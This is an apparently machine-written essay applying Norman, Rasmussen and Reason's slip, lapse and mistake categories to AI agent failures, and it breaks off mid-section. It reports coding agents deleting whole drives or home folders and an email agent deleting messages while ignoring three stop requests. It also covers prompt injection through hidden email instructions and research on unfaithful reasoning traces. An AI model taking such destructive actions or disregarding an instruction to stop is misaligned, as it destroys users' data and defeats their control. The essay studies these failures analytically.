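# Slips, Mistakes and the Skill-Rule-Knowledge Levels Applied to AI Agent Failures

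## The human error categories and the parts of an AI agent

Human error research studies how people's actions fail to achieve their goals. The field developed between psychology and safety engineering, and it is best known for distinguishing slips from mistakes. A person slips when they have an adequate plan but do something else, and makes a mistake when they do exactly what they planned but the plan cannot achieve the goal. Most of the vocabulary comes from the American psychologist Donald Norman, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the British psychologist James Reason. Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) combined these ideas into one scheme, the Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS).

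An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a situation, chooses an action through a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. Agents edit code, fill in web forms and search company records, and descriptions of their failures often sound like descriptions of human error. For example, an agent skips a step or applies a familiar fix to the wrong bug. Whether the resemblance extends beyond the descriptions is an open question. Few papers have applied the human error categories directly to agents, so anyone who uses these terms for agents has to argue for each correspondence and be careful about what the terms mean for people.

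### Norman's account of slips

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as performing an action other than the one intended. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection and the rest from sources such as Reason's earlier papers, accident reports and studies of pilot error. Much of the material is domestic. For example, one person threw a soiled shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. Norman declined to give percentages for each type of slip because observers choose which errors to record, which would make the figures misleading.

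To explain how someone can intend one thing and do another, Norman proposed that organised units of memory, which he called schemas, control skilled action. The topmost schema corresponds to the intention, such as driving home. Activating it also activates lower schemas for parts of the job, such as braking and following the route. Each of these fires when conditions match its trigger closely enough, without the driver having to think about it. In Norman's example, he is driving to the fish store, and the route is almost the same as his route home. He needs an extra schema for the turn that differs. If that schema has weakened by the time he reaches the junction, he follows the stronger habit and arrives home without any fish. His intention was right throughout, but a lower schema did not fire when it should have.

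Norman sorted slips into failures in forming the intention, in activating schemas and in triggering them. He listed poor choices of goal, bad decisions and faulty problem solving only to note that they are not slips. But he did count cases where someone misreads a situation and then acts correctly for the one they think they are in, such as typing prose into a text editor that is in command mode. This is odd by his own definition, since the typist did what they meant to do. Reason later classed a very similar failure, applying a familiar solution in the wrong circumstances, as a mistake.

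### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory and was concerned with control room design. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he wanted to give designers a usable description of how trained operators perform in daily routine and in rare emergencies. He distinguished three levels of performance.

At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and a practised routine, such as riding a bicycle, then runs as one smooth pattern without conscious control. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule of the form "if this, do that", which puts the practised routines in order. They may have learned the rule from experience or from someone else's instruction or recipe, or worked it out beforehand. The goal often stays unstated, because the situation brings to mind a rule that has worked before. At the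 knowledge-based level, the person has no such rule, so they have to make the goal explicit, think of possible plans and test them, either by trying them out or by working through a mental model, an internal picture of how the system functions.

Rasmussen conceded that the line between skill and rule is blurred and shifts with training and attention. He also remarked that people can report the rules they use. Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen (1983)*, derived a test from this remark: if a person cannot explain how they do something, they are doing it by skill. The levels also operate together, as when a driver steers by skill while reasoning about where a diversion leads.

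Rasmussen used a single flowmeter on a control panel to show that each level uses information differently. An operator who holds the needle at a set point by correcting each drift treats the reading as a signal, a continuous quantity to track. The same operator may treat the reading as a sign, which prompts a stored action. When the valve is open, one reading is normal and another prompts the operator to adjust the flow. When the valve is closed, a wrong reading prompts the operator to recalibrate the meter. If the reading is still wrong after recalibration, no stored rule applies, and the operator has to treat it as a symbol, reasoning about what in the pipework could cause it, such as a leak.

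Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who works with software services, gives plainer examples: a thermometer for the signal, a traffic light for the sign, and an error log for the symbol. These are easy to remember, but they tie each category to a kind of display. Rasmussen held that the category usually depends on the intentions and expectations of the person looking at the display.

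Shifting from sign to symbol can be hard under pressure. Rasmussen quoted testimony from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One explained that he had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. Nobody had written a procedure for what was happening, but another operator recalled that the crew were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

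### Reason's error types and the moves between levels

Reason's interest in error began with an incident while he was making tea in the early 1970s. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) recounts that he was about to spoon tea into the pot when his cat started howling for food, and he spooned cat food into the pot instead. Both routines were automatic and involved putting something into a container, and the noise had distracted him at the critical moment.

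His working definition of error covers any planned sequence of mental or physical activity that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. Someone hit by falling space debris while crossing the road has missed their goal but has not erred. A golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree and onto the green has still not performed correctly.

Because the definition of error depends on the plan, Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorted errors by intention. If a person did not intend to act, the act was involuntary and does not count as an error. If they intended to act but the action did not go as planned, they either made a slip, by carrying out an adequate plan wrongly, or had a lapse, in which memory fails and they omit a step or forget what they set out to do. If the action went as planned but missed the goal, they probably made a mistake, meaning that the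 plan was inadequate.

GEMS places slips and lapses at Rasmussen's skill-based level and mistakes at his rule-based and knowledge-based levels. A person makes a rule-based mistake by applying a good rule in the wrong situation or by applying a bad rule. Reason also included failing to apply a good rule. A knowledge-based mistake comes from reasoning with a wrong or incomplete understanding of an unfamiliar situation.

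Reason's hospital examples illustrate the contrast. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment, because they do not know that kidney disease requires one, has made a knowledge-based mistake. Three of these four errors result in a wrong-sized dose, so an investigator could not identify the type of error from the outcome alone.

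The scheme also describes how people move between the levels. Most of the time they act by routine and check on it now and then. Chris Johnson's teaching notes on GEMS divide the check into two questions, whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. The routine continues while both answers are yes. If the person fails to check, or checks badly, a slip or a lapse often follows. When a check finds a problem, the person looks for a familiar pattern and tries the rule that goes with it, perhaps several rules in succession. They start to reason from a mental model only when these rules run out, and they return to routine once the reasoning yields something workable. Reason thought people follow this order to save effort, since they prefer automatic processing even when the situation calls for slow, deliberate thought. Darby points out that, as a result,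 both kinds of mistake arise only after a person has noticed a problem, whereas a slip can happen without that awareness.

### Making tea in a strange kitchen

A guest in a friend's house wants tea. Without much thought, she fills a copper kettle, sets it on the glass-topped stove and turns the dial. When she checks a few minutes later, the kettle is still cold, so she tries what usually works: a higher setting, then another ring. Neither helps, so she has to reason about the cause. Every stove she has used heats the pan from a hot surface, so she concludes from the cold surface that there is no power and goes to look for the fuse box. But this stove works by induction, which heats pans of magnetic metal, and copper is not magnetic. Her error is a knowledge-based mistake because she carries out her search as intended, but bases it on a wrong understanding of the stove.

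The host finds a steel pan and the water boils. The rest is familiar work, and she now makes different kinds of errors. She answers the phone, and when she comes back she pours the water into a teapot with no tea in it, which is a lapse. While chatting, she pours the milk into the host's empty glass instead of her cup next to it, which is a slip. Then she spoons salt into her tea from the jar beside the stove, because that jar holds sugar in every kitchen she knows. This is a rule-based mistake, in which she applies a good rule where it does not fit. She would have made the other sort of rule-based mistake, following a bad rule, if she had boiled the leaves for ten minutes because an aunt once taught her that this improves them.

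Suppose instead that the jars had labels, that she had read them, and that her hand went to the salt while she was listening to the host. This is a slip, because she meant to take the sugar. The tea is just as salty and a camera would record the same movement, so we can tell the two cases apart only if we know what she intended.

The host has also asked guests never to leave the stove on unattended. She remembers this but walks out to answer the phone anyway. This is a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule, and it is neither a slip nor a mistake. Sources differ on how to classify violations. *OntoPret* (2025), a computing paper on how machines might interpret human behaviour, lists them within GEMS, alongside slips, lapses and mistakes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats errors and violations as two separate branches of human failure, and *Classification of Human Failure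 in Chemical Plants* applies that division to 41 accidents in South Korea.

A single event can include both a slip and a violation. In Reason's reading of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, as Darby reports it, a slip left the reactor at too low a power setting, and the operators then continued their test, deliberately breaching safe procedure.

### The agent loop

An agent has two main parts. The model is the neural network that produces text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies the prompt, tools and memory and carries out the actions. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step and the harness handles everything else, from running commands to deciding when the loop is done. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He sometimes calls the harness alone "the agent",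 but comparing an agent with a person requires the wider meaning, which covers both the model and the harness.

In his example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's instruction, standing guidance for the model, definitions of the available tools, the name of the current folder, and a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The model then produces a reasoning trace, which is text it writes before it acts, and a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. In this case, the request is to run a command that prints the contents of the README.

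The harness runs the command and appends the output, called the observation, to the prompt. It then sends the whole prompt back to the model, which chooses the next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user, in this case to report that it has added the diagram. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is called the trajectory.

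Codex makes each request self-contained by resending the conversation history, so the model relies on the text in that request. The context window is the maximum length of that text. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there.

Bolin does not discuss human error, but Reason listed four stages that an action must pass through. Comparing the README job with those stages gives a first guess at where an agent's planning ends and its execution begins.

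| Reason's stage | The guest making tea | The agent editing the README |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the plan | Decides to boil water and pour it over the leaves | Writes in its reasoning trace that it will read the file and then add a diagram; can also record steps through a planning tool |
| Storing the intention | Keeps the leaves in mind while she answers the phone | Retains the plan in the prompt, or in the shorter version that replaces it |
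| Carrying it out | Pours the water | The model writes a tool call and the harness runs it |
| Monitoring | Checks that the pot holds tea | Reads the observation and compares it with the plan |

The user's instruction comes before all four rows. It sets a goal, which the agent then makes a plan to meet, so an agent that misunderstands the request can carry out its plan perfectly and still fail.

The human error categories fit AI agents least well at execution. When a cook reaches for the wrong jar, the decision and the movement are at least different kinds of event, but a model produces its reasoning trace and its tool call by the same process, one token at a time. If the trace names one file and the tool call edits another, the failure looks like a slip. If the model writes a correct call but the harness runs it wrongly, the failure is more like a faulty stove than a cook's slip. The trace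 also may not reflect what drives the action, in which case a mismatch between the two is weaker evidence about intention.

People who label agent failures make roughly the same distinction. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in agent trajectories with three main headings: reasoning, control-flow (such as repeating a step or stopping too early) and action. These headings record where in the trajectory a failure appears, whereas Reason's categories depend on what the actor intended. A wrong tool call can follow from either a good plan or a bad one.

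Rasmussen argued that when the artificial intelligence programs of his day matched human performance in successful cases, this did not show that they worked as people do, because behaviour that is well adapted to a task mostly reflects the task. A system's limits and errors are the informative evidence, and today's agents have many of both. One question is whether their failures sort into slips, lapses and mistakes as people's do, which requires something in the agent that can stand in for an intention. Another is whether agents share the human pattern across the three levels, close to reliable in routine action and prone to error when they have to reason about something unfamiliar.

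## Slips and lapses: when an agent's action departs from its plan

A short argument supports the claim that agents can make slips:

Premise 1: A slip requires an intention that is distinct from the action.

Premise 2: An agent's stated plan or reasoning trace can serve as that intention.

Conclusion: When an agent's action contradicts its stated plan or reasoning trace, the agent has made a slip.

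Premise 1 follows from Norman and Reason's definition of a slip. Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, which extends their scheme to language models, a subject neither of them was writing about. The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises support, because an action can contradict a plan for other reasons.

### One model writes both the plan and the action

One objection is that agents cannot satisfy premise 1. The same process produces both the trace and the tool call, so arguably the call is just more text and there is no separate intention for it to depart from.

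But a plan and an action can be distinct even when they share a source. A person uses the same brain to write a shopping list and to take the wrong tin off the shelf. Premise 1 requires that the plan come before the action and influence it, and that the action can still differ from the plan.

There is good evidence that an agent's reasoning influences its actions in at least one simple setting. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent that moves through a grid drawn in text, where it must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They gave the model the prompt for one decision together with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced an immediate choice, the model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to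 0.17 for the move it had originally made for that prompt. Adding just one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct also usually changed the move, though less often when the model strongly favored its first choice.

An agent's action also sometimes differs from the decision it has just written. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker, write each decision on a labelled line and then give the action in a form the software could execute. The two disagreed in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rates are low partly because the model only had to repeat a word it had just written. Following a plan through fifty tool calls is harder, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines mismatches between longer plans and the actions that follow them.

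### What a reasoning trace reveals about intention

A more serious objection to Premise 2 is that the trace may not describe whatever drives the action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions that precede the written reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would call a tool, using the model's internal activations from just before the first word of reasoning. The probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that did not.

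They then pushed the activations along the direction that separated the two outcomes. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. After the push, it set the volume to 100, reasoning as if the user wanted that.

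These results are weaker evidence against premise 2 than they first appear. The two models were small, and the decision had only two options. If a request plainly matches one of the available tools, the prompt alone makes a tool call predictable, so a successful prediction does not prove that the model had already decided. The pushes are stronger evidence, but they show only that outside interference can produce a misleading trace, not that ordinary traces mislead. The early signal may also be missing when the model has to work out the answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%).

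A model's written reasoning seems to affect its answer more when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took written reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, altering one should often make the answer wrong. Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration mattered far less than the task.

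This is awkward for premise 2. Norman and Reason locate slips in routine action, and Jia and Mu found that written reasoning constrained answers least on easy tasks. If agents follow the human pattern, slips should be most common in the work where traces are the weakest evidence of intention. The experiment leaves some doubt about this, because a model that ignores a planted error may be robust to it and might still have relied on its own correct steps. It also tested question answering without tools. But the result agrees with earlier work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

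In the grid experiments, the model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through the trace. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open-weight models also tended to continue their traces after the answer was settled. Much of a trace may therefore be narration that follows a decision.

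A trace written after the decision may still describe the agent's intention correctly. If the trace and the action disagree, the action may have departed from the decision, which would be a slip, or the trace may be inaccurate and the action went as intended. For commercial agents, investigators have little evidence for judging which is more likely. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish some, use different methods.

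So premise 2 needs weakening. A trace is evidence of an agent's intention, and it is better evidence when the task requires written reasoning and when the agent states a decision just before it acts.

### Contradictions that are not slips

Searching traces for contradictory wording is also likely to produce many false alarms when counting slips. When Wang inferred the poker agents' decisions from phrases such as "should raise" in their free text, the apparent mismatch rate rose from under 2% to between 22% and 26%. The agents often mentioned several options before choosing one, and the software picked out the wrong phrase.

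A change of mind can look like a slip too. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. If an agent's trace shows that it first favoured going left, then found a reason to go right and did so, the agent has not slipped, because the relevant intention is its last decision before the action.

Some contradictions lie entirely within the plan. In one poker hand, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to justify calling. It restated its rule to raise whenever its estimated chance exceeded the required chance by more than five points. It then decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength", and called. The execution was sound because the action matched the decision. Wang describes the error as an invalid inference. In Reason's scheme, the closest category is failing to apply a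 good rule, which is a rule-based mistake.

An agent may also abandon a commitment because another course is easier. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes mismatches between what an agent says it will do and what it does from mismatches between its stated reasoning and its actual computation. This distinction is useful because an investigator can identify the first kind from the trajectory alone. But a broken promise to follow a procedure may be closer to a violation than to a slip, and an investigator cannot tell which it is just by comparing stated and actual behaviour.

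### Execution errors without a human-like mind

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to discuss these failures without settling what agents intend. They trace incidents to system factors, such as training and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as the available tools and information; and cognitive errors. Following a method developed for nuclear power plants, they divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They define all four as observable flaws in the agent's outputs or behaviour on the task, and say explicitly that this implies no human-like mental state.

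The paper's example is a coding agent that adds payments to a website. The agent fails at observation if it overlooks relevant existing code, and at understanding if it does not realise that subscriptions require repeated billing. It fails at decision-making if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists. It fails at action execution if it chooses a suitable approach but leaves out error handling while writing the code.

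Human error research has a similar option in a list by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, which describes only how behaviour visibly departs from a plan. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, contrasts this list with Reason's categories, which explain errors by their mental causes. Hollnagel's types include omitting an action, repeating one and reversing the order of two. An observer with the planned steps and a recording can apply them without any theory of the person's mental processes.

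This reply removes the need to attribute a mind to the agent, but someone still has to say what the plan was, because Hollnagel's types are departures from a plan. Ezell and colleagues' category of action execution is broader than Norman's slip. An agent could leave out error handling because it dropped a step it had planned, which would be a lapse, or because it had never learned that the step was necessary, which would be a knowledge-based mistake. Ezell and colleagues suggest using reasoning traces to explain such errors, but acknowledge that traces are not always faithful.

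An agent's action can still be called a slip in a minimal sense if it departs from an adequate plan and there is independent evidence of that plan. This definition implies nothing about awareness, and it leaves open how an investigator should gather the evidence.

### Two proposed tests

Two working tests could help. Both are proposals, not established measures.

In the named-action test, the investigator compares the tool call with the last decision before it in the trace. If that decision names a different action, the call is a candidate slip. In the read-back test, the investigator shows the agent its action and asks whether it meant to do that. If the agent says no without having learned any new facts about the world, that also suggests a slip. This test is based on how people recognize their own errors. A guest who pours milk into the wrong glass can see the error by looking at the glass,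 but the guest who puts a copper kettle on an induction hob has to learn how induction works first.

The read-back test needs some controls. The investigator should ask the question before the result of the action arrives, because the result usually contains new facts. The investigator should also word the question neutrally and ask it about correct actions too, since a model that apologises readily may disown any action. A second look also gives the model more time to reason, so it may notice a flaw in its plan that it had missed, and the test would then count some mistakes as slips.

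Okcu and colleagues came close to running such a test. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, they separately asked the model about the same position, and it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. The model could therefore state the relevant fact but had not acted on it, which is consistent with a slip. However, these are only three illustrative cases, and asking directly about the wall may have drawn the model's attention to it.

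Using both tests together helps distinguish slips from decisions that the trace misreports. Suppose the trace names one file but the call edits another. If the agent says it didn't intend the edit, the edit was probably a slip. If it says the edit was intended and can explain why, the trace was probably a poor record of the decision.

### Malformed calls and files with the same name

Suppose an agent sends a tool call without a required date field. If it has filled in that field correctly twenty times in the same trajectory, it evidently knew the format, and the omission looks careless. The read-back test should confirm this, because the agent should notice the missing field when it rereads the call. If nobody gave the agent the format and it guessed wrongly, rereading will not help, and the error is a knowledge-based mistake. Ezell and colleagues list incomplete tool instructions as a contextual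 factor, so an investigator using their framework would also check what the harness supplied.

Harnesses tend to obscure the difference because they commonly return an error message that names the missing field. If the agent then adds the field, this doesn't show whether it already knew the field was required.

Suppose a project has one `settings.py` in its `app` folder and another in its `tests` folder, and an agent edits the one in `tests` when the task requires changing the one in `app`. As with the salted tea, the same result can come from a slip or a mistake. The agent has made a slip if it named `app/settings.py` in its trace. If it named `tests/settings.py`, it did what it planned and made a mistake.

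In a third version of the case, which is probably common, the agent writes in its trace that it will change `settings.py` but doesn't give the folder. The named-action test can't settle this case because the plan fits both files. The read-back test may help. An agent that sees the full path and immediately identifies it as the wrong file probably had the right one in mind earlier, while one that notices no problem probably never distinguished the two.

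### Deleted drives

Delete commands that reach the wrong folder are harder to classify, and several have caused losses. The best-known case involves Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The user, whom The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies only as Tassos M., was a photographer building an app to rate and sort photographs. He had turned on a mode that let the agent run commands without approval. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, he needed to restart a server and asked the agent to clear its cache first. On 27 November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026), the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, a Windows command that deletes everything on the D: drive without confirmation. He could not recover the files, although he had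 backed up most of them elsewhere. Google said it was investigating.

The agent stated afterwards that its command had "incorrectly targeted" the root of the drive instead of the project folder. This is poor evidence of a slip, even though it reads like an admission that the action was unintended. Tassos M had already asked whether he had ever given permission to delete the drive, so the agent could have based its statement on the leading question and the news of the damage.

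The public accounts also don't establish whether the model itself wrote `d:\`. If it did so while its trace referred to the cache folder, this was a slip. But an article in the AI Incident Database attributes the deletion to a path parsing error, citing logs that the agent had reviewed. If that is right, the model may have written the correct path and Windows may have cut it short.

In June 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked its agent to move a folder from the desktop to another drive. The user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, reproduces the log. The agent moved the folder, then decided to delete the empty one left behind. It described its command as removing one desktop folder, and the command contained that folder's full path. But the path was in quotation marks inside a longer quoted command, and the agent had put backslashes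 before the inner quotation marks. Windows misread the command and began deleting the whole C: drive. The user lost about 200 gigabytes of data and had to reinstall Windows. Cursor's staff replied that they already knew about the behaviour and that the agent should have deleted only the one folder.

On the named-action test, this looks like a slip, since the agent said it was deleting one folder but its command destroyed much of a drive. But the agent apparently wrote the command it intended and was wrong about how Windows would interpret the quotation marks. Gizmochina (2026) describes an earlier AI-written script that emptied a drive in a similar way, and notes that the backslash method does work in some command-line settings. Notebookcheck adds that PowerShell, the Windows command tool in that earlier case, requires a different character. The agent's error fits Reason's rule-based mistake,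 since it applied a good rule in the wrong situation. Norman would probably have called it a slip, as he did when someone typed prose into an editor that was in command mode.

The read-back test supports Reason's classification. In its next reasoning step, the agent called the deletion a mistake without prompting from the user. But by then the terminal had returned a long list of "access denied" messages from all over the drive, so the agent had new information. A fair test would be to show the agent the command before it runs and ask which folder the command would delete. If the agent named the desktop folder, it had a wrong belief about quotation marks, but if it named the C: drive, it had slipped.

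Agents in different tools have made the same quoting error, which also suggests that models have learned a rule and are misapplying it, rather than occasionally failing to do what they meant. This is not conclusive, because human slips recur in predictable places too, such as the junction where Norman's route to the fish store leaves his route home.

In another deletion, reported by the software company Docker, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` while cleaning up an old project. The first three items are project folders, and the last is the user's entire home folder. The computer parsed and ran the command correctly, so the error must lie in what the model wrote. The model made a slip if it had last decided to delete only the three project folders, and a mistake if it had decided to include `~/` because it misunderstood what that meant.

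### Norman's subtypes in agents

Norman distinguished several kinds of slip by how they arise, and four have possible counterparts in agents. The studies and incident reports do not use his terms, so each match is an interpretation.

In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a less familiar one, as when someone who meant to stop for fish drives straight home. Liu, Dehghan and Ganhotra (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 trajectories of coding agents given different plans or none. Agents without a plan fell back on workflows they had absorbed in training. These were habits but not capture errors, because the agents had no other plan for the habits to displace. Two other findings fit capture better. Extra early steps in a plan could make agents perform worse, particularly when the steps did not suit the model's usual approach, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced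 departures from it. Norman's account would predict this if the plan weakens over time and the habit does not. But the researchers supplied the plan, and an agent may have had reasons to depart from it.

Wang's poker results contain another possible slip. When Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its own stated rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time, as if a general habit of caution had displaced the rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these errors. But the agent also gave reasons for its caution, such as a weak hand, whereas someone who means to go elsewhere but drives home by habit has no such reasons and is surprised to arrive there. The poker errors therefore look more like mistakes with a habitual bias.

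In a description error, a person performs the right action on the wrong object because their intention did not specify the object closely enough. The hypothetical trace that names only `settings.py` would lead to such an error. None of the deletions above is a good example, because Windows, not the agent, confused the desktop folder with the drive, and a user's home folder has little in common with a project's test folder.

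A data-driven error occurs when something in the surroundings triggers an action that the person did not intend. In Norman's example, someone who means to phone a secretary to report a room number dials the room number instead, because it is in plain view. The nearest agent counterpart is prompt injection, in which text in an email or on a web page redirects the agent that reads it. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. The public record does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's or recognised them and complied anyway. In either case, it may have adopted a new goal and carried it out successfully, which is not a slip. It would be a data-driven slip if the trace showed that the agent was still pursuing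 the user's task when its tool call followed the email's instructions.

Loss of activation is Norman's term for an intention that fades before the person completes it. Its more familiar form is forgetting, which Reason classed as a lapse, but Norman also included performing steps in the wrong order. An Antigravity user's report, *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a possible example. The agent wrote a command to read each file, transform its contents and write them back. The command opened each file for writing first, which erased the contents of about 54 files before the agent's code could read them. Hollnagel would call this a reversal. Whether it was also a slip depends on whether the model would have spotted the wrong order by rereading the line.

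### An instruction lost when the context was shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to an agent called OpenClaw. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces the conversation history with a shorter version. In her account, the shorter version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox", but the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails.

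If Yue is right about the cause, this is a good example of a lapse. The agent's earlier behaviour on the test inbox suggests that it could follow the instruction, and the failure occurred at the stage Reason called storing the intention. The lapse belongs to the agent in the wider sense, the model and harness together, because the model acted on a prompt that no longer contained the restriction. A person who forgets an instruction may still recall it given a cue, but once compaction removes an instruction from the prompt, the model cannot recover it unless the harness kept a copy that the model can look up.

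Yue offered this explanation herself but was not sure it was complete. She had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and she thought she might have missed some. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent continued when she told it to stop. Her screenshots, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

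## Mistakes: misapplied familiar solutions and wrong diagnoses

Reason divides mistakes into rule-based ones, where the faulty plan comes from a stored rule, and knowledge-based ones, where it comes from reasoning about an unfamiliar situation.

*Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors*, a study of professionals, makes the same distinction in terms that are easier to apply. In a rule-based error, the person has the necessary knowledge but uses it incorrectly. In a knowledge-based error, the task is so complex or unfamiliar that it requires new knowledge. A doctor who orders a sensible test too early makes a rule-based error. According to *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, junior doctors commonly decided to run an investigation such as an electrocardiogram before they had checked the patient's airway.

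### Telling the two apart in a trajectory

Suppose an agent has to repair a web application whose tests fail with the message "connection refused". The cause is a wrong database port in a settings file. In one run, the agent writes that the database must be down and restarts it. In another, it reads the code that selects the port, wrongly concludes that an environment variable overrides the settings file, and changes the variable.

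In both runs the agent did what it intended to do, so neither contains a slip. The restart is a rule-based mistake because the agent applied a familiar fix to the wrong case. A stopped database often causes this message, and restarting it is then the right response. Changing the variable is a knowledge-based mistake because the agent worked out an explanation of how this application works, and one statement in it was false.

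The trajectory offers some clues about which kind of mistake occurred. An agent that matches the case to a known solution tends to name the problem within a sentence or two and go straight to the standard fix, which would have worked in the more common case. When an agent reasons about an unfamiliar case, it tends to inspect the system first, and its error is usually a specific claim about the system that others can check. These clues can be wrong, since a model can write a long justification for a fix it chose by matching.

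An investigator can also ask the model about the missing fact in a fresh conversation. If it readily answers that "connection refused" can mean a wrong port, it had the knowledge but did not use it, which points to a rule-based mistake. Asking would not reveal which setting takes priority in this application, because the model could learn that only from the application itself.

### Strong-but-wrong rules

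In *Human Error*, Reason explained the misuse of good rules by supposing that rules compete. Several may partly match a situation, and which one is chosen depends on how closely its conditions match and on its strength, meaning how often it has worked before. A rule that has often worked can therefore be chosen over one that fits the present case better. Reason called the resulting errors "strong but wrong", and the Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* describes them as behaviour that fits past practice rather than current circumstances.

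These errors come from a strategy that usually works. Someone who always follows the strongest rule will be right in most situations and wrong mainly in rare situations that resemble common ones.

Reason lists "first exceptions" and "countersigns" among the conditions that favour these errors, and the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces his list. A first exception is the first case a person meets in which a reliable rule does not hold. The guest who spooned salt into her tea had met one, since the jar beside the stove had held sugar in every other kitchen she knew. A countersign is a cue that the rule does not apply, such as a label on the jar. People can miss countersigns when they have a lot of other information to attend to, which is why Reason listed informational overload separately.

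Psychologists had studied a similar effect long before Reason. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people solved a series of water-measuring puzzles by the same three-jar method, and many kept using it on puzzles with a much shorter solution. This is known as the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Several recent tests of language models use the name or Luchins's design.

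Applying Reason's account to a model requires a counterpart to strength. The obvious candidate is how often a problem and its usual solution appeared together in the training data. This is an interpretation, but some of the evidence below supports it fairly directly.

### Skill files taken as requirements

Agents can also receive rules in writing. A skill file contains reusable instructions for one type of task. When the agent selects the file, the harness adds it to the prompt. Skill files fit Rasmussen's description of the rule-based level, since he said a person may get a rule from someone else's recipe.

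Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for failures that such files cause. They ran the same agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness, on the same task with different skill files or with none. They kept a failure if the run with one file failed an automatic check and the comparison run passed. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they assigned a single root cause by hand to each of the remaining 125 failures.

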